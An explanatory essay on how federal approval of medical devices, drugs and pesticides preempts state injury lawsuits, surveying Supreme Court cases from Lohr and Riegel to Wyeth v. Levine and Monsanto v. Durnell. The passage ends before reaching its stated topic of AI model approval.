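# How Federal Approval of Medical Devices and Drugs Limits State Injury Lawsuits, and What That Implies for Approving AI Models

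## How can federal approval of a product stop a state lawsuit?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It determines whether many US lawsuits over dangerous products can proceed, because injured people mostly sue under state law, while federal agencies decide whether some of the riskiest products may be sold. If federal law displaces the state rule behind a lawsuit, the judge dismisses the case without a jury considering whether the product was dangerous. Courts have developed the rules of preemption most fully for prescription drugs and medical devices, many of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale. Five Supreme Court decisions between 1996 and 2013 established most of these rules, and they are the natural starting point for asking which lawsuits would survive if Congress required federal approval of AI models before release.

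### What an injured person claims

A tort claim is a lawsuit seeking compensation for a wrongful injury. Most tort law is common law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. A patient hurt by a drug or device often can seek compensation only through a state tort claim. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA administers, gives injured people no right to sue under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* (2013).

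Lawyers sort product claims into three types, which a hospital infusion pump can illustrate. In a manufacturing defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product departed from its maker's design, as when one pump leaves the factory with a badly soldered valve and gives a patient too much morphine. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the design itself was unsafe. For example, every pump of that model might double the dose when a nurse presses a button twice, a flaw that a cheap software change would have prevented. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker left out important safety information, such as when it knew that the pump stops near an MRI scanner but didn't say so in the manual.

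Federal approval affects some of these theories more than others. A badly soldered valve usually violates the specifications that the agency approved, so the patient and the agency both want the maker to meet them. In a design or warning claim, the patient asks a jury to find that the product or label the agency approved was not good enough.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when it conflicts with their own state's law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides the resulting doctrine into express preemption, which Congress writes into a statute, and implied preemption, which courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose or from a conflict with state law.

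Express preemption depends almost entirely on the words Congress chose. Many statutes bar state "requirements", and the Supreme Court reads that word to include common-law duties unless the statute indicates otherwise, because a verdict against the pump maker for a missing warning in effect requires it to add the warning or keep paying damages. The Federal Boat Safety Act uses narrower wording, barring states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that differs from the federal one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that this phrase covered only enactments, so a common-law suit over boat safety could proceed. One reason was that the word "a" suggested a discrete statute or rule. Another was that a "law" broad enough to include common law would also have included regulations, making the word "regulation" redundant.

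Another common phrase bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. It displaces state law even where a company could easily obey both. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court applied such a phrase to strike down California slaughterhouse rules that went beyond the federal ones.

Implied preemption does not require a clause in the federal statute that expressly overrides state law. Its narrowest form, impossibility preemption, applies when a party cannot obey both federal and state law. The Supreme Court's usual example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, so that no avocado is legal under both. The Court has called impossibility a "demanding defense", but its generic drug decisions found impossibility even though the maker could have asked the FDA for help or stopped selling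 the drug.

Obstacle preemption is looser because it can apply even when a company could obey both laws, if the state rule would interfere with what Congress or the agency was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff claimed that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, partly to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags, and the Court held that a jury could not take that choice away. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the Court allowed a suit over a rear seatbelt, although federal rules had also given carmakers a choice there, because preserving that choice had not been a significant aim of the seatbelt rule. It is hard to predict which aims a court will find significant. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon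 obstacle preemption because it lets judges strike down state law over purposes that appear nowhere in the statute's text.

Field preemption is the most sweeping kind. Where Congress has taken over a whole subject, such as nuclear safety, even state rules that agree with federal law must give way. Yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed a punitive damages award for a worker contaminated with plutonium, finding it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have removed all judicial recourse from injured people without saying so. Field preemption plays only a small part in FDA cases. Courts have often declined to apply it there because states have long regulated the same products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026).

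### The presumption against preemption

A judge's starting assumption matters in close cases. Under the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court traces to *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), judges assume that a federal statute does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The presumption reflects respect for the states as governments in their own right. In 1996 the Court said it applies in "all pre-emption cases."

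The Supreme Court has applied the presumption against preemption inconsistently. It relied on the presumption in 2009 to let a patient sue a brand-name drug maker, then ruled for generic drug makers in 2011 and 2013 without relying on it. In 2016, in a case about Puerto Rico's debts, it suggested that the presumption does not apply when Congress has written a clause expressly overriding state law. The Congressional Research Service counted four federal appeals courts that had since stopped applying the presumption to such clauses, and one that still applied it in areas the states have historically regulated.

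Some justices would go further and discard the presumption against preemption entirely. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), in a brief supporting the pesticide maker Monsanto, counted five who had at some point rejected it as inconsistent with the Supremacy Clause. They read the clause's last word, "notwithstanding", as an instruction to courts not to strain to reconcile federal law with conflicting state law. The count comes from an advocate, and it includes Justice Scalia, who died in 2016, so the five are not a majority of the present Court.

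The justices' general attitudes don't predict results very well either. In April 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in *Hencely v. Fluor* against a military contractor that claimed implied preemption. Justice Thomas wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett and the three liberal justices. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggested from this vote that Monsanto might struggle to find five votes in its pending case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. But Monsanto won seven votes in June, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Four justices, including Thomas, rejected preemption in April and accepted it in June, most likely because Monsanto, unlike Fluor, could point to an express preemption clause.

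### Savings clauses

Congress can also include a savings clause, which does the opposite of a preemption clause by preserving some or all state law. Some savings clauses provide that nothing in the statute preempts a given category of state law. Others provide that complying with federal standards does not excuse anyone from common-law liability, or that existing remedies remain available.

These clauses do not protect lawsuits from every kind of preemption. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a clause of the compliance type, and the Court agreed that this clause kept the airbag suit outside the statute's express preemption clause. The suit still failed, because the Court held that the savings clause did not limit obstacle preemption. A drafter who wants injured people to keep their lawsuits therefore has to consider implied preemption too. Congress came closer to doing so in its 2022 cosmetics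 law, which provides that neither the law nor the FDA's rules under it shall "modify, preempt, or displace any action for damages".

### What the FDA examines, and what the maker may change

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes replacement heart valves and parts of pacemakers. Lower-risk devices must meet general controls, such as labeling rules, and Class II devices may also face special controls, such as performance standards. A device that needs review takes one of three main routes, depending on its class and what is already on the market, while a drug takes one of two.

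| Route | What the FDA examines | What the maker may change without asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (high-risk devices) | Studies of the device itself, its design, manufacture and label; whether they give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Nothing that affects safety or effectiveness; very little on the label |
| 510(k) clearance (most moderate-risk devices) | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Changes that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness and do not greatly alter the intended use |
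| De Novo classification (new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) | Evidence about the device itself; whether general or special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | As for 510(k) clearance, within any special controls |
| New drug application (brand-name drugs) | Full reports on safety and effectiveness, the ingredients and the proposed label | The maker may add or strengthen a warning, but may not make major changes to the formula |
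| Abbreviated application (generic drugs) | Whether the drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name drug and carries the same label | Almost nothing: the label must stay the same as the brand-name label |

The two older device routes differ greatly. For premarket approval, the maker usually files a multivolume application, and the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing it, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The agency weighs probable benefits against probable risks, so it can approve a device that carries serious risks. It once approved a heart pump for children although fewer than half of the children who used it survived, because the alternatives were also poor. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, filed in the same case, put the approval rate at about 60%. After approval, the maker must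 report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing its device and shows that the device has the same intended use as an older one and either the same technology or technology that raises no different safety questions. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way, some of them high-risk, and gave premarket approval to 32. When Congress created the system in 1976, it let devices already on sale stay on the market until the FDA called for full applications, and it let equivalent new devices join them. A pacemaker could therefore reach patients without any formal federal finding that it was safe.

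A new kind of device has no older one to match, so it would fall into Class III by default, even if its risk was modest. Congress added De Novo classification in 1997 to address this. The FDA examines the evidence for the device itself and places it in Class I or II. Later products can then use that device as their comparison for 510(k) clearance.

For drugs, the important difference (last column of the table) is that a brand-name maker can strengthen its warning as soon as it learns of a new danger and seek the FDA's approval afterwards, while a generic maker has to wait for the brand-name label to change. The generic maker also relies on the brand-name drug's safety trials, having done none of its own.

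### Why devices have a preemption clause and prescription drugs have none

The 1938 statute that required makers to submit new drugs to the FDA had no preemption clause for any product. A drug application generally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA could show that the drug was unsafe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, Congress shifted the burden of proof to the maker and also required evidence of effectiveness. It provided that the new amendments would invalidate a state law only where the two were in "direct and positive conflict".

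Until 1976, the FDA could act against a bad medical device only once it was on the market, and the U.S. Supreme Court described the introduction of new devices as "left largely for the States to supervise as they saw fit." The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, was introduced in 1970. Doctors linked it to serious infections, several deaths and many pregnancies, and thousands of tort claims followed. California passed a law in 1970 that required its own premarket approval of devices. By 1976, thirteen states had statutes or rules on devices, and manufacturers faced the prospect of seeking approval state by state.

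Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created the federal device system and displaced competing state ones. Under the preemption clause, 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), no state may "establish or continue in effect" for a device any requirement that is "different from, or in addition to, any requirement applicable" to it under the federal statute, and that "relates to the safety or effectiveness of the device" or to another matter the federal requirement covers. A state can apply to the FDA for an exemption. The clause does not mention lawsuits. California's approval law was plainly a "requirement", but the text did not make clear whether a jury's verdict was one too, or whether every FDA decision on a device imposed a federal requirement that a verdict could contradict.

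The cases that followed depended on what the federal agency had decided about the product and whether the maker could lawfully have done what state law required. The agency's decision matters most under an express clause like the one for devices. That is why suits survived 510(k) clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* but mostly failed against premarket approval in *Riegel*, and why *Durnell* could extend *Riegel* to pesticide labels. Prescription drugs have no such clause, so the outcome has depended on whether the maker was free to act. The brand-name company in *Wyeth v. Levine* could have strengthened its warning, but the generic companies in *PLIVA v. Mensing* and *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* could not.

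## Why does full approval shield device makers when clearance does not?

Under the 1976 clause, a patient's ability to sue depends on how much the FDA had already decided about the device. Clearance usually involves few FDA decisions that a jury could contradict, whereas premarket approval fixes the design, the manufacturing process and the label. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two cases against Medtronic, twelve years apart.

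### A cleared pacemaker lead

Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker. In 1987 doctors gave her a Medtronic model whose lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her physician thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida over the lead's design and manufacture. They also claimed that the company had known of earlier failures and had not warned about them.

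In the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Medtronic argued that the federal clause barred all of these claims. All nine justices disagreed about the design claims. The Court held that clearance is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had only compared the lead with leads sold before 1976, and if those were dangerous, the new one could be just as dangerous. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device" and that suggesting otherwise would be misbranding, a federal labeling offense. Since the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form, a Florida jury could find the design defective without contradicting a federal design requirement.

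The Court also noted that premarket approval review took an average of 1,200 hours, while clearance took about 20, figures from 1987 congressional hearings. The hours were evidence of the kind of review each device received, but the legal conclusion didn't rest on them. Justice O'Connor agreed that the design claim could proceed simply because a finding of equivalence places no requirement on a device.

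The justices split 5–4 over the manufacturing and warning claims, where federal rules did exist. Labels had to list hazards, and factories had to follow "good manufacturing practices", a set of rules less than ten pages long that covered devices in general. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that these rules were too general to displace state law because the FDA had not weighed the competing considerations for pacemaker leads and reached a decision. He also cited an FDA regulation under which state law gives way only to "specific requirements applicable to a particular device". Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices Scalia and Thomas, replied that the statute refers to "any requirement" and does not require the federal rule to be specific.

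The justices also disagreed about whether a common-law duty counts as a "requirement" under the clause, and this disagreement turned out to matter more. Stevens and three colleagues thought it rarely would, but Justice Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote for Lohr, thought it often would. He imagined a federal rule that hearing aids must contain a two-inch wire and a state rule that the wire must be one inch. The federal rule would override the state rule. If a jury found that any wire longer than an inch was negligent, the manufacturer would face the same conflict, and Breyer doubted that Congress meant to give one jury more power than a state's own regulators. Although the patient won the case, Breyer and O'Connor's group made up five votes for treating tort duties as requirements.

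### An approved catheter

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor tried to widen a diseased coronary artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter, which had received premarket approval two years earlier. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and warned doctors not to inflate it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued Medtronic under New York common law, challenging the catheter's design, manufacture and label. Donna continued the case after he died.

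The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic 8–1 in *Riegel*, with Justice Scalia writing. He applied a two-step test:

1. Has the federal government established requirements specific to this device?
2. If so, does the state claim rest on a requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones?

Premarket approval easily satisfied the first step. *Lohr* had treated clearance as an exemption from safety review, but premarket approval "*is* federal safety review". The FDA had examined this particular catheter, found reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective, and required Medtronic to make it with almost no departures from the approved specifications.

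The second step depended on whether New York's tort duties were "requirements". Five justices had said in *Lohr* that such duties could be, and the Court now held that they were. A court awards damages only after finding that the defendant broke a legal duty, and the Court had long described the threat of damages as a "potent method of governing conduct". It had already read "requirement" to include tort duties in cases about cigarette advertising and pesticide labels, and Scalia thought Congress was entitled to rely on that settled meaning. He also argued that if state tort law pushed a manufacturer toward a catheter that was safer but less effective than the approved one, it would disrupt the federal scheme as much as a state regulation would.

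Donna Riegel also argued that New York's duty of care was not a requirement "with respect to" devices because it covered every product. Similar reasoning had helped Lohr with her manufacturing and warning claims. But the Court held that the general duty became such a requirement when New York applied it to the catheter. *Riegel* thus kept *Lohr*'s treatment of clearance but reduced its protection for general tort duties.

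The resulting shield covers only about 1% of the devices that the FDA let onto the market by these two routes in 2005. It also was not closely tied to how dangerous a device was. According to a 1983 House report cited in *Lohr*, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices since 1976 had come in through clearance. Two patients with equally risky implants could therefore have quite different rights, depending on the route each manufacturer had taken.

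### Parallel claims and the narrow gap

Even full approval doesn't block every suit. The clause bars only state duties that differ from or add to federal ones, so a state can still award damages when the manufacturer has broken a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. The infusion pump with the badly soldered valve is a clear example, because the same lapse violates both the federal approval and state tort law. *Lohr* allowed such claims even where state law also requires the patient to prove negligence, because that extra element makes the state duty narrower than the federal one. *Riegel* confirmed that parallel claims can proceed, but the Riegels had raised the argument too late. The trial court had let them pursue a claim that Medtronic broke federal manufacturing standards, then ruled for Medtronic on that claim before trial.

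*Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) also barred state suits based on fraud against the FDA. Patients injured by bone screws in their spines claimed that a consultant had won clearance by lying to the FDA about the screws' intended use, and that they would not have received the screws otherwise. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law impliedly preempted the claim. It reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and needs discretion over when to use them. The Court also worried that applicants who feared such suits would send the agency far more information than it wanted. Finally, the alleged wrong depended entirely on federal disclosure requirements, not on a traditional state-law duty.

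*Riegel* and *Buckman* together limit a patient's suit in two ways. Under *Riegel*, the 1976 clause bars the suit unless the manufacturer's conduct violated federal law. Under *Buckman*, the patient can't sue merely because of that violation, so the claim must also rest on a duty that state tort law recognizes independently.

The litigation over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead showed how hard this gap can be for patients to use. The FDA approved the lead, a thin wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart, in 2004 as a supplement to an earlier approval. Some of the wires fractured, which could cause needless shocks or prevent a lifesaving one. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. Thousands of patients sued.

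In 2010 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the consolidated cases. It treated the challenge to the lead's design as a challenge to the FDA's decision to approve it. On warnings, the patients cited a regulation that lets manufacturers strengthen the label of an approved device before the FDA signs off. The court held that the regulation allowed a stronger warning but did not require one, so a state duty to give one would still add to the federal requirements. The manufacturing claims failed because the patients had not identified a specific term of the approval that Medtronic had broken. One judge dissented on the manufacturing claims because the approval file was confidential and the patients had not had the chance to obtain it. Medtronic agreed to pay about $268 million to settle, though the patients were bargaining from a weak legal position.

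Other appeals courts have been more generous to patients. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), the Seventh Circuit let a hip-implant patient proceed without first naming the exact federal specification, because she could hardly have known it before seeing the manufacturer's files. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that a company had negligently failed to report problems to the FDA, because state law already recognized a duty to warn through third parties.

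Patients also need public information to know that anything has gone wrong. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined an FDA program that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of the public database between 1999 and 2019. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but the hidden reports had no such effect. A right to sue over violations is less useful when only the manufacturer and the agency can see the evidence.

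### Juries against agencies

Scalia defended the result in *Riegel* partly by arguing that an agency can judge a design better than a jury can. FDA experts can ask how many lives a more effective but riskier device will save. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", he wrote, because the patients who benefited "are not represented in court." This is a real problem for a product like a defibrillator, which may have kept thousands of people alive but failed in the patient whose case the jury hears. But Scalia overstated the problem, because many states tell juries in design cases to weigh a product's usefulness against its risks, and a manufacturer can call witnesses to describe the benefits.

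Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought Congress had never meant to end these suits. Congress knew that patients had filed more than 500 Dalkon Shield lawsuits by early 1976, yet nothing in the record suggested that it wanted to stop such claims. In her view, Congress wrote the clause to control state approval systems like California's. She also pointed out that tort suits over drugs had continued for decades, even though drug approval is at least as rigorous as device approval. Scalia answered that Congress could have written the same clause for drugs and chose not to.

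On policy, Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that even thorough regulation may miss a product's dangers and that lawsuits add a separate layer of protection. The FDA had since changed its position and supported Medtronic. Ginsburg would have let manufacturers show the jury the FDA's approval as evidence of due care, and raise a preemption defense where a claim actually conflicted with that approval. The jury could then consider how the agency had weighed the device's benefits, but could still reject the agency's judgment.

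Sprint Fidelis supports Ginsburg's position on one important point. An agency can weigh only the risks it knows about, and the extent of the fractures became clear after approval. The argument for deferring to the FDA's judgment is much weaker when the agency never weighed the danger. Ginsburg noted that *Riegel* had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges after approval, but the Eighth Circuit dismissed the Sprint Fidelis cases anyway.

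Evidence on how companies reacted to *Riegel* partly supports each side. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that approvals in high-risk device categories rose after the decision, relative to low-risk ones. This fits Scalia's concern that liability was keeping devices from patients, though a count of approvals doesn't show whether the additional devices were good. Physicians also changed how they used devices, which Gentry and McMichael read as a sign that liability had moved from manufacturers to doctors. That shift is plausible, since the doctor in Riegel's own case ignored two instructions on the label.

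Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and confirmed that litigation over devices with premarket approval dropped after 2008. They also found that while a major case was active, typically for about seven years, the defendant's chance of filing an application for a new product in the same category in a given year fell by about 40%, from roughly 37% to 22%. The slowdown did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were less often associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

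*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the same two economists, found a wider effect when lawsuits threatened companies that supplied polymers for implants. Those suppliers could lose far more than they earned from implants, and innovation fell sharply across the implants that depended on them. Liability seems to do the most damage when it falls on a company with little stake in the product. When it falls on the manufacturer, it temporarily reduces the number of new products in one category but probably makes products safer. Horvath's *Medical Device Dangers* suggests that lawsuits could do this by giving manufacturers a reason to produce information about risk, despite the expense, and to disclose it. Overall, the studies suggest that the problem Scalia worried about is real but smaller than he implied.

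### From devices to pesticide labels

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must register a pesticide before it can be sold, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA maintained that conclusion after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

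In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, seven Supreme Court justices held that federal law barred a Missouri claim over a pesticide label that lacked a cancer warning. The pesticide statute forbids state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, wording very close to the device clause. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned much as Justice Scalia had in *Riegel*. Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must find that its label contains every warning necessary to protect health, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the agency approves or requires a new one. The approved label was therefore a federal requirement, and a Missouri requirement to warn of cancer would add to it. Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive" because if premarket approval of a device creates requirements, so does approval of a pesticide label.

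The obvious difficulty was *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court's only earlier decision on this clause. Farmers alleged that a pesticide's label had failed to warn them that the product would stunt crops in certain soils, and the Court declined to hold their claims preempted. Kavanaugh distinguished the case because the EPA had not reviewed whether the pesticide worked, but does review whether pesticides are safe. This resembles the distinction between clearance and approval, because in both settings a finding displaces state law only on a question that the agency examined.

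The line is sensible, but Justice Jackson, in a dissent joined by Justice Gorsuch, made a good case that *Bates* had not drawn it. Outside its account of the facts, *Bates* mentioned the missing review of effectiveness only once, to support an alternative argument. In *Bates*, the Court also sent the farmers' warning claim back to the lower courts to compare the state duty with the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides. Jackson wrote that there would have been nothing to compare if an approved label settled the matter.

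Jackson mainly argued that Durnell had a parallel claim. Federal law prohibits selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and Missouri law requires much the same. The pesticide statute provides that registration is no defense to a federal offense and is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance, meaning evidence that others can rebut. The device statute has no such provision. To show that an approved label could be unlawful, Jackson used an example involving Roundup itself. The EPA approved a label in 1999, then decided that it failed to protect users from leaks and penalized Monsanto for misbranding.

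Kavanaugh replied that the provision on registration concerns federal enforcement, not state lawsuits, and that Jackson was comparing the two duties at "far too high a level of generality". The case depends largely on how broadly those duties are described. Nearly every warning claim is parallel if both governments are said to require adequate warnings, but almost none is if the EPA is said to require this label and Missouri another. The majority feared that the broad description would leave the preemption clause without effect. Under Jackson's reading, the clause would still have blocked states from changing wording that the statute or EPA regulations specifically prescribe.

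The two sides also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without permission. Jackson listed at least six occasions on which the EPA had let companies add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. The majority read the regulations differently, but said the disagreement didn't matter because the EPA had not required the warning, even if Monsanto could have added it. The same reasoning defeated the warning claims over Sprint Fidelis. Under an express clause of this kind, a patient's claim does not survive just because the manufacturer was free to add a warning.

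Durnell also worried about new evidence emerging after a label is approved. The Supreme Court answered that the EPA has ways to respond. Manufacturers must report new information about harm or face civil and criminal penalties, and the agency can demand more data, order new warnings or cancel a registration. It must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition it to act and challenge a refusal in court. These tools can correct a label for future users, but they don't compensate people who are already ill, and they don't always work quickly. A federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 interim decision on glyphosate in 2022, and Roundup's label still had no cancer warning when the justices ruled. The majority also said it would be unfair for a state to punish a company afterwards for using the label that federal law required at the time.

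*Durnell* is narrower than *Riegel* in one respect, because the pesticide clause covers only labeling and packaging. *Bates* had already held that claims of defective design and manufacture fall outside it. States may also ban a pesticide altogether. But Kavanaugh noted that similar labeling clauses cover other products, citing statutes on meat, eggs, cosmetics and nonprescription drugs, among others.

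Justice Thomas joined the majority in full but questioned whether an agency's approval of a label is "law" under the Supremacy Clause, which gives supremacy to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. He wrote that if it isn't law, it is hard to see how it can displace state law, and if it is, the agency is arguably making law, which the Constitution reserves to Congress and the president. Both parties had assumed that approval counts as law, and no other justice joined his opinion. He also conceded that, as long as courts treat agency decisions as binding, states probably shouldn't force companies to contradict them. If the Court adopted his view, *Riegel* would be in doubt as well, because the requirements that defeated the Riegels' suit came from the FDA's approval of one catheter.

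## Why can patients sue over brand-name drugs but rarely over generic ones?

*Riegel* and *Durnell* depended on clauses that bar state requirements even when the manufacturer could have met them. No such clause covers prescription drugs, so drug cases depend mostly on whether it was impossible for the manufacturer to follow both state and federal law, and on how much freedom brand-name and generic manufacturers each have to change their warnings.

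### The brand-name maker's power to warn

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her local clinic with a migraine. The clinic injected Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, into her muscle, but that didn't help enough, so she returned later that day. This time a physician assistant injected the drug directly into a vein, a method called IV push. Phenergan causes gangrene if it enters an artery, and some of this dose did. Doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

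Trial evidence in *Wyeth v. Levine* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009) showed that a slow drip from a hanging bag would have almost eliminated the danger. A drip starts with saline, which doesn't flow properly if the needle has missed the vein. Phenergan's label warned about gangrene and described injection through a working IV line as "usually preferable", but it had no specific warning about IV push. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to reflect her earlier settlement with the clinic. The assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain, but the jury decided these errors didn't excuse Wyeth.

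Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. But the "changes being effected" regulation lets brand-name makers strengthen a warning as soon as they apply to the FDA for approval. Wyeth said the regulation covered only newly acquired information, but Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that this includes new analyses of old data. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections, and Wyeth had known about the first since 1967. It could have studied the growing number of cases and warned doctors about IV push.

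Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both laws. It would still have won if it had "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but the trial judge found that neither the company nor the agency had given more than passing attention to the choice between push and drip. Stevens also stressed that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. The FDA could not order a company to revise its label until 2007.

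Wyeth also claimed obstacle preemption, arguing that juries would upset the FDA's balance of risks and benefits. It relied on the preamble to a 2006 labeling regulation, in which the FDA declared an approved label both a "floor" and a "ceiling". The Court gave this statement no weight. Congress had not authorized the FDA to preempt state drug law, so the preamble was only the agency's opinion, and its value depended on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it was. When the FDA proposed the regulation in 2000, it had said that the rule would not preempt state law, so the states never had a chance to comment on the opposite view. For decades the agency had also treated lawsuits as a useful supplement to its own work, and it didn't explain how they had become a problem.

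Justice Breyer joined the majority but added that the FDA might be able to set a ceiling on labeling requirements through a specific, lawful regulation. The FDA's general position failed in *Levine* partly because the agency had announced it without making a rule that anyone could test against the evidence.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia, dissented. He thought the real question was whether a jury could overrule the FDA's judgment that Phenergan was safe to inject, and argued that the agency had studied IV push closely. In 1975 FDA officials who knew of five amputations raised the problem with Wyeth. The next year an advisory committee recommended another warning but did not recommend removing the method from the label. By Alito's count, the physician assistant had ignored at least six warnings. He also noted that the FDA allows doctors to inject a cancer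 drug made from mustard gas directly into a vein, and found it odd that a Vermont jury could demand more caution for a nausea drug.

Alito's history makes it hard to believe that the FDA had barely considered IV push. But it mainly shows that the agency wanted to keep the method available, and the verdict didn't require Wyeth to remove it, because the jury found only that the warning was inadequate. Alito's best evidence that the FDA had refused a stronger warning was that Wyeth proposed new wording in 1988 and the agency later told it to keep the old text. However, the Vermont courts found the new wording no stronger, and the federal government conceded that the FDA had apparently rejected it over formatting.

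### What counts as a refusal

*Levine* did not define "clear evidence", and lower courts disagreed about its meaning for ten years. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. The drug slows the breakdown of old bone, which can also keep tiny cracks from healing. More than 500 patients sued after their thigh bones broke, often with little or no force. One 70-year-old woman's leg gave way while she was unlocking her front door.

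In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to approve a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused because stress fractures might not be clearly related to the breaks that doctors were reporting. It invited Merck to fix and resubmit the application, but Merck withdrew it. Merck added a warning about "atypical femoral fractures" only in 2011, on the FDA's orders. Merck argued that the 2008 refusal proved the FDA would have rejected any earlier warning. The patients replied that the FDA had objected to the wording, which made a serious injury sound minor.

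Justice Breyer's majority opinion set out two things that a manufacturer must show:

1. It fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required.
2. The FDA told it that the agency would not approve a label with that warning.

The FDA must also have acted within the authority that Congress gave it, since only federal law can displace state law. A judge decides whether the manufacturer has met the test. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit had left a jury to decide whether an FDA refusal was "highly probable". According to SCOTUSblog, the new definition concerns an irreconcilable conflict between state and federal law, not a heightened standard of proof. Having a judge decide helps manufacturers end a weak case before trial, but the new definition helps patients by making it harder for manufacturers to rely on guesses about what the FDA would have done.

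The justices did not apply the test to Merck, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Decides Prescription Drug Preemption Case in Favor of Drug Manufacturer* noted despite its title. All nine agreed to send the case back, but they seemed to expect different results. Justice Thomas would have rejected Merck's defense outright. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted his view that no agency action "with the force of law" had prohibited Merck from adding the warning. Justice Alito wrote separately, joined by Roberts and Kavanaugh. According to Citeline's *Product Liability*, these three appeared sympathetic to Merck because the FDA maintained that it had decided not to require a change.

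A federal judge in New Jersey ruled for Merck again in 2022. In September 2024 the Third Circuit revived the patients' claims, relying on the presumption against preemption. It found the FDA's refusal letter ambiguous, because the agency might have rejected only Merck's wording, not every possible warning about thigh fractures. Under this reading, a manufacturer that proposes a poor warning can't use the FDA's refusal as a defense for failing to provide an adequate one.

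### The generic maker's duty of sameness

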